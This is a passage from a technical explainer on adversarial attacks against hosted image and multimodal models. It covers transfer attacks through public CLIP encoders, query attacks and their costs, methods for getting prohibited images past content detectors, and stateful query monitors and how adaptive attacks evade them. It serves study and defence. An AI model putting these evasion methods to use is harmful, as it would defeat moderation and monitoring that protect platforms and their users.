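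The same study measured how well adversarial examples transfer between different kinds of model. A deep network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82 and 38.27 percent of the examples, depending on the kind of model used to create them. A decision tree was the easiest to fool, misclassifying between 47.20 and 89.29 percent. Some of the variation in these rates may be due to the size of the perturbations, since those computed on decision trees were far smaller than the rest.

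Some perturbations probably transfer simply because they contain a faint picture of what the attacker wants the model to detect. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes one image in which inspection reveals a figure resembling Elon Musk with a cigarette, along with legible fragments of the words "Elon" and "smoke". Any model that recognises the concept may respond to it, wherever its class boundaries lie. Such images are borderline adversarial examples, because a careful observer can see part of what misled the model.

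### When the attacker has to guess

In the digit experiments, the attacker had the right classes and data much like the target's. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) criticises earlier research for going further and giving the attacker exactly the same training data as the target. It studies an attacker who cannot query the target and whose substitute model shares only some of the target's data or classes. The attack's success did not rise steadily with the overlap, and it varied between datasets. This hampers the attacker, who can't tell in advance whether his examples will work, but the provider can't tell how exposed it is either.

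A targeted attack can work even when the attacker's model and the target model have no classes in common. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) describes a method in which the attacker first works out which of his model's classes tend to go with which of the target's. He then steers the image towards the class in his model that corresponds to the one he wants. The method sometimes worked, but an attacker whose model already has the right classes can skip the step of finding these correspondences.

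The most thorough test on ready-made services is *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and the image services of Baidu and Alibaba. They trained substitute models without using the targets, on a small set of about 500 photographs in each of ten classes. They varied the substitute's design, its training and the attack method, and made 36,000 adversarial examples from 200 photographs for each of two tasks. Most of the attack methods kept the max norm of the change to 0.1 or less. The researchers considered this a stress test, since people could sometimes see faint noise.

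Scoring the answers was harder than with digits. A service may call a baseball "sports", or return the right label along with several wrong ones. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand which labels counted as correct for each class and ignored labels below a minimum confidence. An example succeeded if none of the remaining labels was correct. They also recorded how often the service returned the same wrong label as the substitute, which is roughly what a targeted attack needs.

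| Service | Correct label lost, average over methods | Substitute's wrong label returned, average | Correct label lost, selected random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The averages are far below the rates for digits, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to secrecy. The averages reflect what an attacker would achieve by picking a method at random, and choosing a better method did improve the results. The figures can't be used to rank the services, because the minimum confidence was 50 percent for Google and AWS but 10 percent for the other two. They also include photographs that a service would have mislabelled without an attack. A wrong label in the second column could appear alongside the right one, so the attack had not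 always displaced the correct answer.

The most surprising results are in the last column, for which Mao and colleagues used no gradients. They shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, tried up to 1,000 such patterns on a substitute model, and sent the service one that fooled the substitute. This beat the average of the computed attacks on every service. They give no figure for patterns that had not first fooled the substitute, so the services may simply have been bad at handling that much noise, as Hosseini and colleagues had found for Google's in 2017.

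The single-step gradient-sign method transferred better than projected gradient descent, although projected gradient descent is stronger on the substitute. Mao and colleagues suggest that projected gradient descent relies too much on details that only the substitute has. But the single-step method also moves every pixel value by the full amount, which gives its perturbation a larger Euclidean norm, and in their data success was much more closely related to the Euclidean norm than to the max norm. The single-step method may therefore transfer better partly because its perturbation is bigger.

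These experiments offer little general guidance for attackers. No design for the substitute network was best, and greater depth didn't reliably help or hurt. Starting from a network already trained on a large image collection helped with targeted attacks on photographs but slightly hurt untargeted ones. The services' accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict their resistance to attack.

### Public encoders as ready-made substitutes

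An attacker in 2016 had to build a substitute model and hope that it resembled the target, but today an attacker can often download one that does. OpenAI released the weights of CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures and their captions, and many models that answer questions about images use CLIP or a closely related encoder. Even if nobody outside a provider knows exactly which encoder its hosted model uses, an encoder trained on similar captioned pictures probably represents images in a similar way.

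This changes the calculation. The attacker no longer needs the target's classes, because he works with the encoder's description of the image, a list of numbers $g(x)$, before any label or sentence exists. For a targeted attack, he picks a second picture, $x_t$, showing what he wants the model to see, and looks for a small perturbation that makes the two descriptions agree. Most methods are variations on

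$$\max_{\|z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\cos\big(g_k(T(x+z)),\, g_k(T(x_t))\big)\Big]$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two descriptions point the same way. The sum runs over several public encoders $g_k$ so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the quirks of any one encoder. The average runs over random changes $T$, such as crops and resizing, which helps the perturbation survive preprocessing that the attacker can't see. He does all of this on his own computer and sends the provider no queries until he submits the finished image, so the doubling rule no longer matters.

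*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used three public versions of CLIP in this way. It paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target pictures and tried the same pairs on 15 models. An attacker can reuse the same three encoders against every provider without repeating the setup.

Adding substitute encoders makes the attack more successful, but the gains shrink. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies shopping agents that read product images, reports rounded success rates against GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model. The attack succeeded 13 or 16 percent of the time with one substitute, depending on which was used, 41 percent with both, and 45 percent with four. The first two substitutes already had most of what the public models shared with GPT-4o.

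The same study gives a rough idea of how much an unfamiliar encoder helps the defender. An attack that succeeded 82 percent of the time on the reference CLIP model succeeded 52 percent of the time on EVA-CLIP, a related model, and 45 and 39 percent on two encoders from outside the CLIP family. The study presents these figures as preliminary. If they hold up, choosing an encoder from outside the CLIP family roughly halves the attacker's success rate.

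Commercial models are harder targets than models that researchers can download. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes this to substitute models differing more from commercial targets. To compensate, its attacks on commercial models combined several substitutes with random changes to the image. Preprocessing offers limited protection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found that its images still worked after common kinds of degradation, and that a screenshot of one misled a reverse image search.

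By October 2026, the targeted transfer attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) had an average success rate of 66.7 percent against five current hosted models. The older finding that targeted examples almost never transfer between image classifiers therefore doesn't apply to these models.

Secrecy also protects a custom model less when the model is built on a public encoder. A company that fine-tunes CLIP on its photographs may keep the new model and the photographs secret, but an attacker can still download the original CLIP. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) studied DenseCLIP, which adapts CLIP to find objects in a picture, and produced adversarial examples that fooled both models. The researchers knew which version of CLIP DenseCLIP was built on, whereas an outsider attacking a company's model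 might have to guess the version or might find it in the company's documentation.

### What secrecy still buys

Papernot and colleagues attacked the same digit-recognition model with and without its weights, which gives one measure of the value of secrecy. The model had received adversarial training at a max norm of 0.3. At a slightly larger norm of 0.4, examples computed on the model itself succeeded 29.56 percent of the time, compared with 10.30 percent for examples computed on a substitute model. Secrecy therefore cut the attacker's success rate by about two thirds on a model that was already fairly resistant.

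A model trained on weaker adversarial examples, at a strength of 0.15, gave the opposite result. At an attack strength of 0.3, examples computed on the model itself succeeded 10.12 percent of the time, and those computed on the substitute succeeded 38.54 percent of the time. The training had made the model's own gradient unreliable for finding nearby errors without removing them, and the substitute's gradient pointed to them more reliably. An attacker with the weights would probably have succeeded more often by taking many small steps instead of one. The example still shows that hiding or distorting the gradient does not protect a model as well as removing the errors would.

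Secrecy also makes each attempt less likely to succeed, so the attacker needs more of them. If attempts are independent, an attack with success rate $s$ takes $1/s$ tries on average. That is about 14 at the average rate for AWS in Mao and colleagues' study, and between two and three at the rates for unfamiliar encoders in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*. Needing 14 tries is a real obstacle for someone who must fool a face-recognition gate in person, but it barely hinders someone uploading pictures from a disposable account.

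The remaining protection depends on what is secret. A provider that trains its own encoder on its own data keeps more from an attacker than one that adapts a public model and withholds only the final weights. Replacing the model regularly may not help if the new version processes images in much the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) found that attacks succeeded at least as often on Claude 4.7 as on the earlier Claude 4.6.

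The most dependable benefit of keeping the weights secret is that an attacker can't be sure an image works without trying it on the hosted model, where the provider can record each query.

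## What querying reveals to the attacker and to the provider

Each query gives the attacker an answer that may show whether a change to the picture helped, and gives the provider a copy of the picture. In a query attack, the attacker improves the perturbation step by step using the hosted model's answers, without a substitute model. This can take twenty queries or several million, depending on what the service returns and what the attacker wants. More queries give the provider more chances to notice the attack.

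### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can recover the gradient by nudging one pixel value at a time, but this is very slow. A 299-by-299 color image has 268,203 pixel values, and nudging each one up and then down takes 536,406 queries to get the gradient for a single step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the pixel values at once, in random directions. (Andrew Ilyas also led the later work on fragile features.) Their method, natural evolution strategies, estimates the gradient of the score for the target label $t$ as

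$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2q\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[F_t(x+\sigma u_i)-F_t(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern of random noise, with one normally distributed number per pixel value, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The attacker submits the image once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted. The bracket is the difference between the two scores. Multiplying it by $u_i$ weights the pattern by how much adding it helped, and reverses the pattern if the difference is negative. Adding the results for all $q$ patterns and dividing by $2q\sigma$ gives an average slope. The attacker then takes a step of projected gradient descent, using $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient, and repeats the process from the new image.

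Ilyas and his co-authors used 50 queries per step, or 25 patterns, to estimate 268,203 numbers. In the linear model from the earlier sections, with all weights the same size, one estimate gets the sign right for only about 50.4 percent of the pixel values. But the errors are random and tend to cancel from step to step, while the small correct part adds up. The combined patterns from 231 steps would get about 56 percent of the signs right. As the last section showed, getting even 55 percent right can move the score dozens of times as far as random noise does.

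They tested the method on Inception v3, an image classifier that they ran themselves but treated as a black box. For each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, they chose a wrong label at random and limited the perturbation to a max norm of 0.05. The attack produced the chosen label for 99.2 percent of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries.

### When the service returns only a few labels

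This method needs a score for the target label, and a service that returns only its top few labels may not give one. For example, an attacker who wants a photograph of skiers to be classified as "dog" may see no score for "dog" to raise.

Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting with a picture of the target, so that its label was already on the list, and gradually replacing it with the photograph they wanted to disguise. Whenever the target label was about to drop off the list, they adjusted the image to raise the label's score. The final image looked like that photograph but kept the target label. With access to only the top label and its score, the attack worked for 93.6 percent of the photographs and took a median of 49,624 queries.

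If the service returns no scores, the attacker can add random noise to copies of an image and use the share that keep the target label as a score. An image that keeps the label in 45 of 50 noisy copies is probably further from the boundary than one that keeps it in 30. With 50 copies per score, a step that took 50 queries now takes 2,500. In a smaller test of 100 photographs, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

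Ilyas and colleagues also tried the second method on Google Cloud Vision. This was harder than attacking Inception v3 because Google did not publish its full list of labels, the number of labels returned varied between images, and the scores were not probabilities. They altered a photograph of skiers until the service gave "dog" a score of 91 percent and "dog like mammal" 87 percent. "Snow" and "winter" remained on the list, but no skiing label did. The max norm of the alteration was 0.1, twice the limit in the other tests. They show only this photograph and give no query count, so the result shows that a targeted attack on the service was possible in 2018 but not how often it would have worked.

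Other label-only attacks work directly with the boundary between two labels. The attacker picks a direction, measures how far the image must move that way before its label changes, and then looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer. The first of these, the Boundary Attack of 2018, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably.

Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on a standard ImageNet classifier, with changes to each photograph limited to a max norm of 0.05. With 100 queries per photograph, a 2020 attack called RayS succeeded 25 percent of the time and the paper's own attack 66 percent. With 1,000 queries, the figures were 89.5 and 97.5 percent. These attacks were untargeted, so their query counts aren't directly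 comparable to the 2.7 million queries that a targeted label-only attack needed in 2018. But the results show that hiding scores hinders an attacker who only needs to get past a filter much less than it used to.

### What the queries cost

Providers usually charge by the query, so a query count can be converted into a dollar cost. In 2018, the image service Clarifai charged 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, and *AdvMind* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quoted the same rate. The table applies this historical price to the three medians, ignoring the free queries, and assumes that the attacker waits half a second for each answer before sending the next query.

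| What the attacker sees | Median queries | Price at $2.40 per 1,000 | Time, one query at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 11,550 | $28 | 1.6 hours |
| Top label and its score | 49,624 | $119 | 6.9 hours |
| Top label only | 2,700,000 | $6,480 | 15.6 days |

At ten times the price, the first attack would still cost 277 dollars, which is little to someone who expects to collect thousands from a doctored invoice. The attacks could also run much faster, because the 50 queries in a step do not depend on one another. If the service accepted all 50 at once, the first attack would take about two minutes. Limiting the number of queries per minute therefore slows the attacker more than slow responses do.

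Liu and colleagues needed an average of about 20 queries for each photograph they got mislabelled on four commercial image services at a max norm of 0.05. Twenty queries would have cost about five cents at Clarifai's old rate. Some companies in the survey described earlier let outsiders make fewer than 100 queries. That limit would have stopped all three typical attacks in the table, but it may not stop one that needs 20.

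### Queries that count against the account

The price list leaves out the risk of losing an account, which matters a good deal when attacking filters. Someone who wants to get a prohibited picture past a filter has to submit many versions of it, and the filter will catch some of them. A website may suspend or close an account that keeps uploading prohibited pictures.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count two kinds of query. A query is flagged if the model gives it a prohibited label, whatever the picture really shows. If $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flagged one, the attack costs

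$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

By this measure, the published label-only attacks performed poorly, because between 50 and 84 percent of their queries received the label the attacker was trying to avoid. An attack that searches along a boundary keeps crossing it, so it can hardly avoid landing on the wrong side about half the time. RayS needed only 328 queries in a typical case, but 244 of them were flagged.

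To estimate how much more a flagged query costs an attacker than an ordinary one, Debenedetti and colleagues looked at the rules of social media sites. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload up to 1,000 photographs to an album. The researchers concluded that a flagged query might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. This is an educated guess, since the sites publish little about their filters, and it assumes that opening new accounts is the attacker's main expense.

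Researchers have redesigned several attacks to make fewer flagged queries, although this requires more unflagged ones. The idea comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. A person with few eggs starts at the bottom and goes up one floor at a time, because then only the last drop breaks an egg.

In a test on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled unsafe, a typical attack with the redesigned RayS took 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The original RayS took 225 queries, but 172 were flagged. On a site that restricts accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need about 12 accounts for the redesigned attack and 25 for the original. Both figures are for changes to the image with a max norm of about 0.125, which a person would notice.

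That perturbation was four times as large as the researchers had aimed for on their own models. They think the 8-bit file format was responsible, because it rounds off the very fine changes that many published attacks make.

The saving was much less attractive for attacks that limit the Euclidean norm. One such attack, HopSkipJump, typically made 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. The redesigned version cut the flagged queries to about 611 but needed more than a million harmless ones. By the formula above, it is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one, a ratio within the range Debenedetti and colleagues estimated. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises their approach because millions of harmless queries can also be costly. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects instead that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough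 to alert a defender.

Both criticisms assume that the attacker works through a product that penalises users for sending prohibited pictures. The commercial detector did not, because its customers pay to send it such pictures. An attacker can therefore practise on a ready-made model through his own account at the ordinary price, so the threat of a closed account protects the customer much less than it appears to. This threat offers more protection to a customer with a custom model, because outsiders cannot practise on that model separately.

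### How a provider can recognise an attack in progress

The provider's logs record the queries an attacker makes while practising on its service. In each step of the score-based attack, the attacker sends 50 copies of one picture with different faint noise added to each, and the picture changes only slightly from one step to the next. Query monitoring looks for such runs of similar queries. Researchers call this stateful detection because the monitor keeps a record, or state, of earlier queries.

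*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design of the monitor. It reduces each incoming picture to a compact fingerprint, compares that with the fingerprints already stored, and then stores it too. If the fingerprint is too close to earlier ones, the service rejects the query or bans the account.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a monitor that keeps a separate history of queries for each account. It converts each queried picture into a short list of numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar lists. For each new query, the monitor computes the average distance between its list and the 50 closest lists in the account's history, and bans the account if that average is too small.

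Comparing queries only within each account's history fails against an attacker with several accounts, since each history then holds only part of the attack. *Blacklight* (2020) uses a single store for all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely and computes a hash for each of many segments of the picture. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical segments and almost certainly different for any others. The rounding removes most small changes, so two nearly identical pictures share many codes. Blacklight keeps 50 codes per picture and flags a query that shares too many with an earlier one. Looking up a code takes about as long in a large store as in a small one, which matters to a provider that receives millions of queries a day.

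Blacklight rejects suspicious queries instead of banning the account, because a ban achieves little if the attacker can open another account. Its designers report that it often caught attacks after a handful of queries. They suggest clearing its store once a day, since the store has to be finite. They estimate that an attacker who kept pausing until the next clearing would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

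A provider can use the queries to infer an attacker's goal as well as to detect the attack. It holds the model's weights, so it can compute the true gradient that the attacker is trying to estimate. Pang and colleagues used this to work out which wrong label an attacker wanted. Their method groups the queries into steps, estimates the image at the centre of each group, and tracks how that image changes between steps. It then finds the label whose score would rise fastest in that direction.

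Pang and colleagues' method identified the attacker's target label with more than 75 percent accuracy on average after fewer than three steps of the attack. At a face-recognition gate, this could reveal which employee the attacker wants to impersonate while the attack is still running. An attacker can add irrelevant queries to hide the target, but this raised the number of queries by more than 60 percent in the researchers' tests. The method assumes that the provider can tell which queries come from the same account.

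### Harmless queries that look like an attack

Many honest customers send similar pictures. A security camera may submit a still of the same corridor every few seconds, and a seller may upload ten photographs of one pair of shoes. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) gave the attack detector Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 camera stills. It flagged all 100 sequences with its recommended settings for small pictures and 96 with its settings for larger ones. Adjusting the settings stopped Blacklight from flagging any of the camera sequences, but it then detected only 53 and 41 of 100 real attacks, respectively.

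Lee and his co-authors add a second check to their own monitor, using the history of the scores. In an attack, each query builds on the last, so the score for the original label tends to move steadily in one direction. They expected no such trend in camera stills. The monitor collects similar queries and, once it has at least 15, uses a standard statistical test to check whether each score depends on earlier ones. A provider can run this check even if it returns only labels, because the model still computes the scores.

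In the same experiment, the new monitor flagged every attack and none of the harmless sequences. But the stills came from a few video recordings, and other cameras may behave differently. For example, a camera filming a car park at dusk could produce scores that fall steadily for an hour.

The researchers also mixed attacks into a longer stream of harmless pictures. On ImageNet, Blacklight's false-alarm rate averaged 42 percent and the new monitor's averaged 6 percent, which is still too high for a busy service. A provider that receives a million queries a day, 100 of them from attacks, would get about 60,000 false alarms, or 600 for every attack query. An ordinary service might see far fewer, because the test stream contained an unusually large share of camera stills, about two in seven of the harmless pictures. But even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean ten false alarms for every attack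 query, and if the provider rejects every query the monitor flags, paying customers won't get answers to some legitimate queries.

Storing queries from all accounts together may cause false alarms. When a news photograph spreads, hundreds of websites may send slightly different copies of it to the same moderation service within an hour. A monitor that ignores which account sent each query could flag these copies as the work of one attacker.

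Keeping a separate query history for each account has a different weakness when a third party hosts the model. If an attacker sends queries through a customer's website, the provider receives them under the customer's account, along with those of honest visitors. The provider cannot single out the attacker unless the customer passes on something that identifies each visitor. Banning the account would cut off the customer and barely inconvenience the attacker.

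### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

A monitor that catches published attacks may still miss one designed to avoid it. The Blacklight paper tests its monitor against several such countermeasures. It also simulates attackers who have somehow obtained perfect gradients, and reports catching all such attacks of one type and 81 percent of another.

Three years after Blacklight appeared, Feng and colleagues showed that attackers could do much better than these tests suggested. They adapted six existing query attacks and ran them against four monitors, including Blacklight and the 2019 design with separate accounts. Against the best of these monitors, the adaptations raised the success rate from close to zero to almost 100 percent on several datasets, even though the monitors could reject queries or ban accounts at any time. The monitors are vulnerable because their reactions give attackers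 information. When a service rejects a query, the attacker learns something about which queries it counts as similar. Feng and colleagues tried several changes to the monitors, but the attacks still succeeded at a high rate.

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported an attack with some added randomness that Blacklight never detected. Under the same conditions, Blacklight detected five rival attacks every time and a sixth 95 percent of the time. Without the randomness, it detected the new attack in more than three quarters of cases. With a limit of 100 queries, the undetected version fooled the classifier on only 41 to 43 percent of the photographs.

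Lee and colleagues proposed their monitor in June 2026 and tested its first stage, which looks for similar pictures, against two of the adapted attacks from 2023. Neither attack produced an adversarial example within 50,000 queries. This is encouraging, but Blacklight had also done well in its designers' own tests, and Lee and colleagues used only 20 pictures each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The attacks also may not have been at full strength. When Lee and colleagues ran them against Blacklight, the attacks succeeded on 35 and 55 percent of the ImageNet pictures and on none of the CIFAR-10 pictures, far below the rates Feng and colleagues had achieved.

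The new monitor may also be too slow. It needed an average of 45 queries to identify an attack on ImageNet pictures, while the attack from January needed only about 20 to fool a commercial service. None of these studies tested the monitor against that attack, but on these averages many attacks would finish before the monitor reacted. Blacklight is faster and flagged one of the rival attacks after an average of two queries. It reacts to similarity alone, which makes it fast but also makes it flag so many camera stills.

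### Attacks that leave little to compare

Query monitoring works only if there are queries to compare. An attacker who computes the perturbation on a substitute model may send the provider only the finished image. According to the 2019 paper that proposed separate histories, its approach "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", meaning attacks prepared entirely offline. That paper's monitor looks for 50 similar queries, and the one from 2026 needs at least 15.

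Adversarial examples made on substitute models succeed less often than those made by querying the target. Ilyas and colleagues report that only 18 percent of targeted examples made on substitutes worked when researchers attacked Clarifai in 2017, while their own query attacks on Inception v3 succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The newer transfer attacks on multimodal models do much better, as the last section described. Failed attempts are also hard to connect with one another. If any picture of a certain kind will do, the attacker can use a different one each time, so the monitor receives only a few unrelated pictures.

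If the attack must use one particular picture, the attacker may have to submit it twice with different perturbations. A monitor like Blacklight could flag the second submission if the provider made it sensitive enough, but it could then also flag honest users, who often resubmit a picture after cropping it or because the first upload seemed to fail.

An attacker can also combine the two methods by computing a first version of the adversarial example on a substitute model and improving it with a few queries to the hosted service. Monitoring queries is therefore most useful where substitutes work badly, such as for a custom model that a customer trained from scratch on private data. Where a public encoder makes a good substitute, monitoring mostly gives attackers a reason to develop their examples on their own machines.

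## Which vision and speech services have been fooled

Query monitoring and hidden scores make an attack harder, but researchers have still fooled commercial services. Between 2019 and 2024 they published successful attacks on image, speech and speaker-recognition products from about a dozen companies, with reported success rates from 2 to 100 percent. A rate of 100 percent often means that the researchers kept changing the input until the service failed, as Hosseini and colleagues did with noise in 2017. The size of the change is therefore usually more useful to a customer than the success rate.

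### Detectors of prohibited images

Many websites use hosted detectors to screen uploads. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019, *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*) tested detectors from AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. They gathered 100 sexual images, 100 violent images and 100 pictures of politicians, which some services flag because people may use them for insults.

The detectors missed many of these images before anyone altered them. Google flagged only 30 of the 100 violent images, and Azure flagged 54 of the 100 sexual ones. Li and colleagues attacked only images that a service had flagged, so each test used between 30 and 95 images. An attack counted as a success only if the service then called the image normal, so a drop from "very likely" to "likely" was not enough.

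The researchers' simplest attacks used ordinary image editing. In one, they added speckles to each image until it got past the detector, up to a density of 50 percent, and this eventually worked for every image on every detector. Edits with a fixed strength gave mixed results. For example, converting pictures to greyscale got 84 percent of the violent images past Baidu's detector but none of the sexual ones.

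For the more careful attacks, Li and colleagues used a network that marks which pixels show a person. In the first attack, a local search, they turned 50 of those pixels black or white one at a time, kept the 10 changes that lowered the detector's score most, and repeated this for up to 30 rounds. In the second, they painted the whole person in the average background colour, so the detector had nothing to flag. They then restored as many pixels as they could without triggering the detector, and counted only results with more than 80 percent of the pixels restored.

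| Detector | Unaltered images flagged, out of 100 | Local search succeeded | Restoring pixels succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, violence | 32 | 100% | 91% |
| Baidu, politicians | 45 | 60% | 82% |
| Baidu, sexual images | 95 | 34% | 46% |
| Alibaba, violence | 67 | 72% | 67% |
| Alibaba, politicians | 49 | 46% | 67% |
| Alibaba, sexual images | 67 | 19% | 36% |
| Google, violence | 30 | not tested | 75% |
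| Google, sexual images | 90 | not tested | 78% |
| Azure, sexual images | 54 | 54% | 80% |

The local search could not be used against Google because it needs a numerical score, and Google returned only words such as "likely". The other attack still succeeded on more than three quarters of the sexual images. AWS is missing from the table because these attacks needed more than the 5,000 free queries it allowed each month.

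Li and colleagues say in summary that the attacks using the person-marking network succeed more than 90 percent of the time, but only 4 of their 27 results for these attacks exceed 90 percent. Those 27 include results for a cruder version that changed up to 2,000 of the person's pixels at once. The longest successful run took 2,820 queries on Baidu, which would have cost less than 50 cents at Baidu's price.

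These perturbations look unusual when measured by the norms in the first section. The local search on Baidu's violence detector needed to change an average of 38 out of about 50,000 pixels. It turned each of those pixels fully black or white, so the max norm was close to 1 even though a person would see only a few specks.

The misses on unaltered images matter as much as the attacks. Of 100 violent images sent to Google's detector, 70 would have got through unaltered, and restoring pixels would have raised that to about 92. A user with several violent pictures to choose from hardly needed an attack. Baidu's detector for sexual images missed only 5 unaltered pictures, but the same attack would have raised that to about 49, so the attack would have caused most of the misses. The researchers chose and labelled the pictures themselves, and a provider might define "violent" differently.

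### General classifiers and weapon detectors

Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, reported success rates above 90 percent against Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai with two queries per image. The attack relied on a guess that these companies had built their classifiers on well-known public networks. Goodman took one such network, ResNet-152, and retrained only its last layer on a small set of pictures. The attack then used projected gradient descent on that substitute to raise a combined loss:

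$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta\,\big\|g(x+z)-g(x)\big\|_2$$

The first term rewards a wrong label. In the second, $\beta$ was 0.1 and $g$ is the output of the network's last convolutional layer, which describes features such as eyes and noses. Raising this term pushes the substitute's description of the altered picture away from its description of the original. If the hosted model extracts similar features, its description should change too. Adding the second term improved the success rate over ordinary projected gradient descent.

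The 90 percent success rate comes from a lenient test on 100 photographs of cats. An attack succeeded if the top label was anything other than "cat", even if "cat" came second. Microsoft's service had already mislabelled 42 of the unaltered photographs. If the 90 percent includes those, the attack changed the answer for only 48 of the other 58, or 83 percent. Mao and colleagues' transfer attacks, which had to remove every correct label, succeeded far less often on average against AWS and Google.

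Goodman judged image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For pixel values from 0 to 255, with a root-mean-square change of $e$, this is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{255}{e}$$

Goodman treats anything above 20 decibels as acceptable. At 20 decibels, $e$ is 25.5, so the typical pixel value has changed by a tenth of the full range. Most people would notice that change in a photograph of a cat, but they would still recognize the cat.

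An attacker may not need a substitute model. In *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, Borkar and Chen (2021) used a free website to lay semi-transparent white patches over photographs of weapons. They raised the transparency setting a few points at a time until the service missed the weapon, while checking that a person could still recognise it. They tested 50 altered images on each service.

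| Service | Weapon missed or mislabelled | Average queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, general object detection | 52% | 3 to 4 |
| Google, general object detection | 36% | 4 to 5 |
| Sightengine, weapon detection | 9% | 2 to 4 |
| Picpurify, weapon detection | 2% | 3 |

Google's service labelled one gun a hat. The two services built to find weapons did much better than the two general ones, which suggests that a customer screening for one thing should prefer a model trained for it. But the numbers are small, and one failure in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent. Sightengine's 9 percent would be 4.5 images out of 50, so that figure must be approximate or based on a different count.

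### Text that a reader overlooks

In another attack on Google's text recognition, Borkar and Chen added words to pictures in small type, in nearly the same colour as the background. The letters were typically 9 to 15 pixels high, and their red, green and blue values, each on a scale of 0 to 255, differed from the background's by a combined total of 20 to 30. They report that in 90 percent of 40 images, Google's service read the text and people who looked briefly missed it.

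This output is wrong even though the words are in the picture. A company that uses text recognition wants to know what people will read in a document, and the service returned text that no ordinary reader would have noticed. The images therefore fit the definition of an adversarial example, since a person judges them as before but the service's output changes.

Borkar and Chen suggest that a fraudster could hide a different name or amount on a cheque. Similarly, the supplier in the invoice example could print a second total in faint type next to the real one, instead of computing a perturbation that turns a 1 into a 7. Success would depend on how the accounting software chose between the two totals, which Borkar and Chen did not test. The trick is also easier to prove afterwards than a computed perturbation, because anyone who raises the contrast can read the hidden text.

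### Faces

Of these experiments, the politician tests by Li and colleagues come closest to an attack on hosted face recognition. The services had to recognise a particular person, and the researchers confined the more careful attacks to the face, which they located with Baidu's free face-detection service. When up to 2,000 pixels were changed, AWS failed to recognise 84 percent of the politicians, Alibaba 86 percent and Baidu 96 percent. In one case, changing 10 pixels was enough to prevent recognition.

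These attacks made a known face go unrecognised. An impostor instead needs the service to accept his face as a particular customer's, which is a targeted attack and usually harder. The politician tests include no success rate for targeted attacks, or for any attack on the service that banks and employers commonly use, which compares a new photograph with a single stored one.

Some people alter their own photographs before posting them so that a face-recognition service won't match the pictures to their names. This is still an attack on output integrity, because someone else relies on the match and doesn't get it. But an attack on output integrity isn't always wrong. This one protects the attacker, and the person relying on the match may be a stalker, or a company that collected the photograph without asking.

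A fraudster's altered image only has to work once, on the day he submits it, but someone hiding from face recognition needs every altered photograph to keep working for years. Other people may have copied the photographs and can run them through each new model. A provider that replaces its model may undo the protection without knowing it existed.

### Why speech is harder to attack

A speech service turns a recording into text by filtering the sound, extracting features from short stretches of it, estimating which speech sounds those features represent, and using a language model to choose a likely sequence of words. An attacker who wants the service to transcribe a particular command has to get every word right. If each word independently came out as intended with probability 0.8, a four-word command would succeed with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41 percent. Real words are not independent,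 because the language model assigns higher probability to familiar phrases, which may help the attacker if the command is common.

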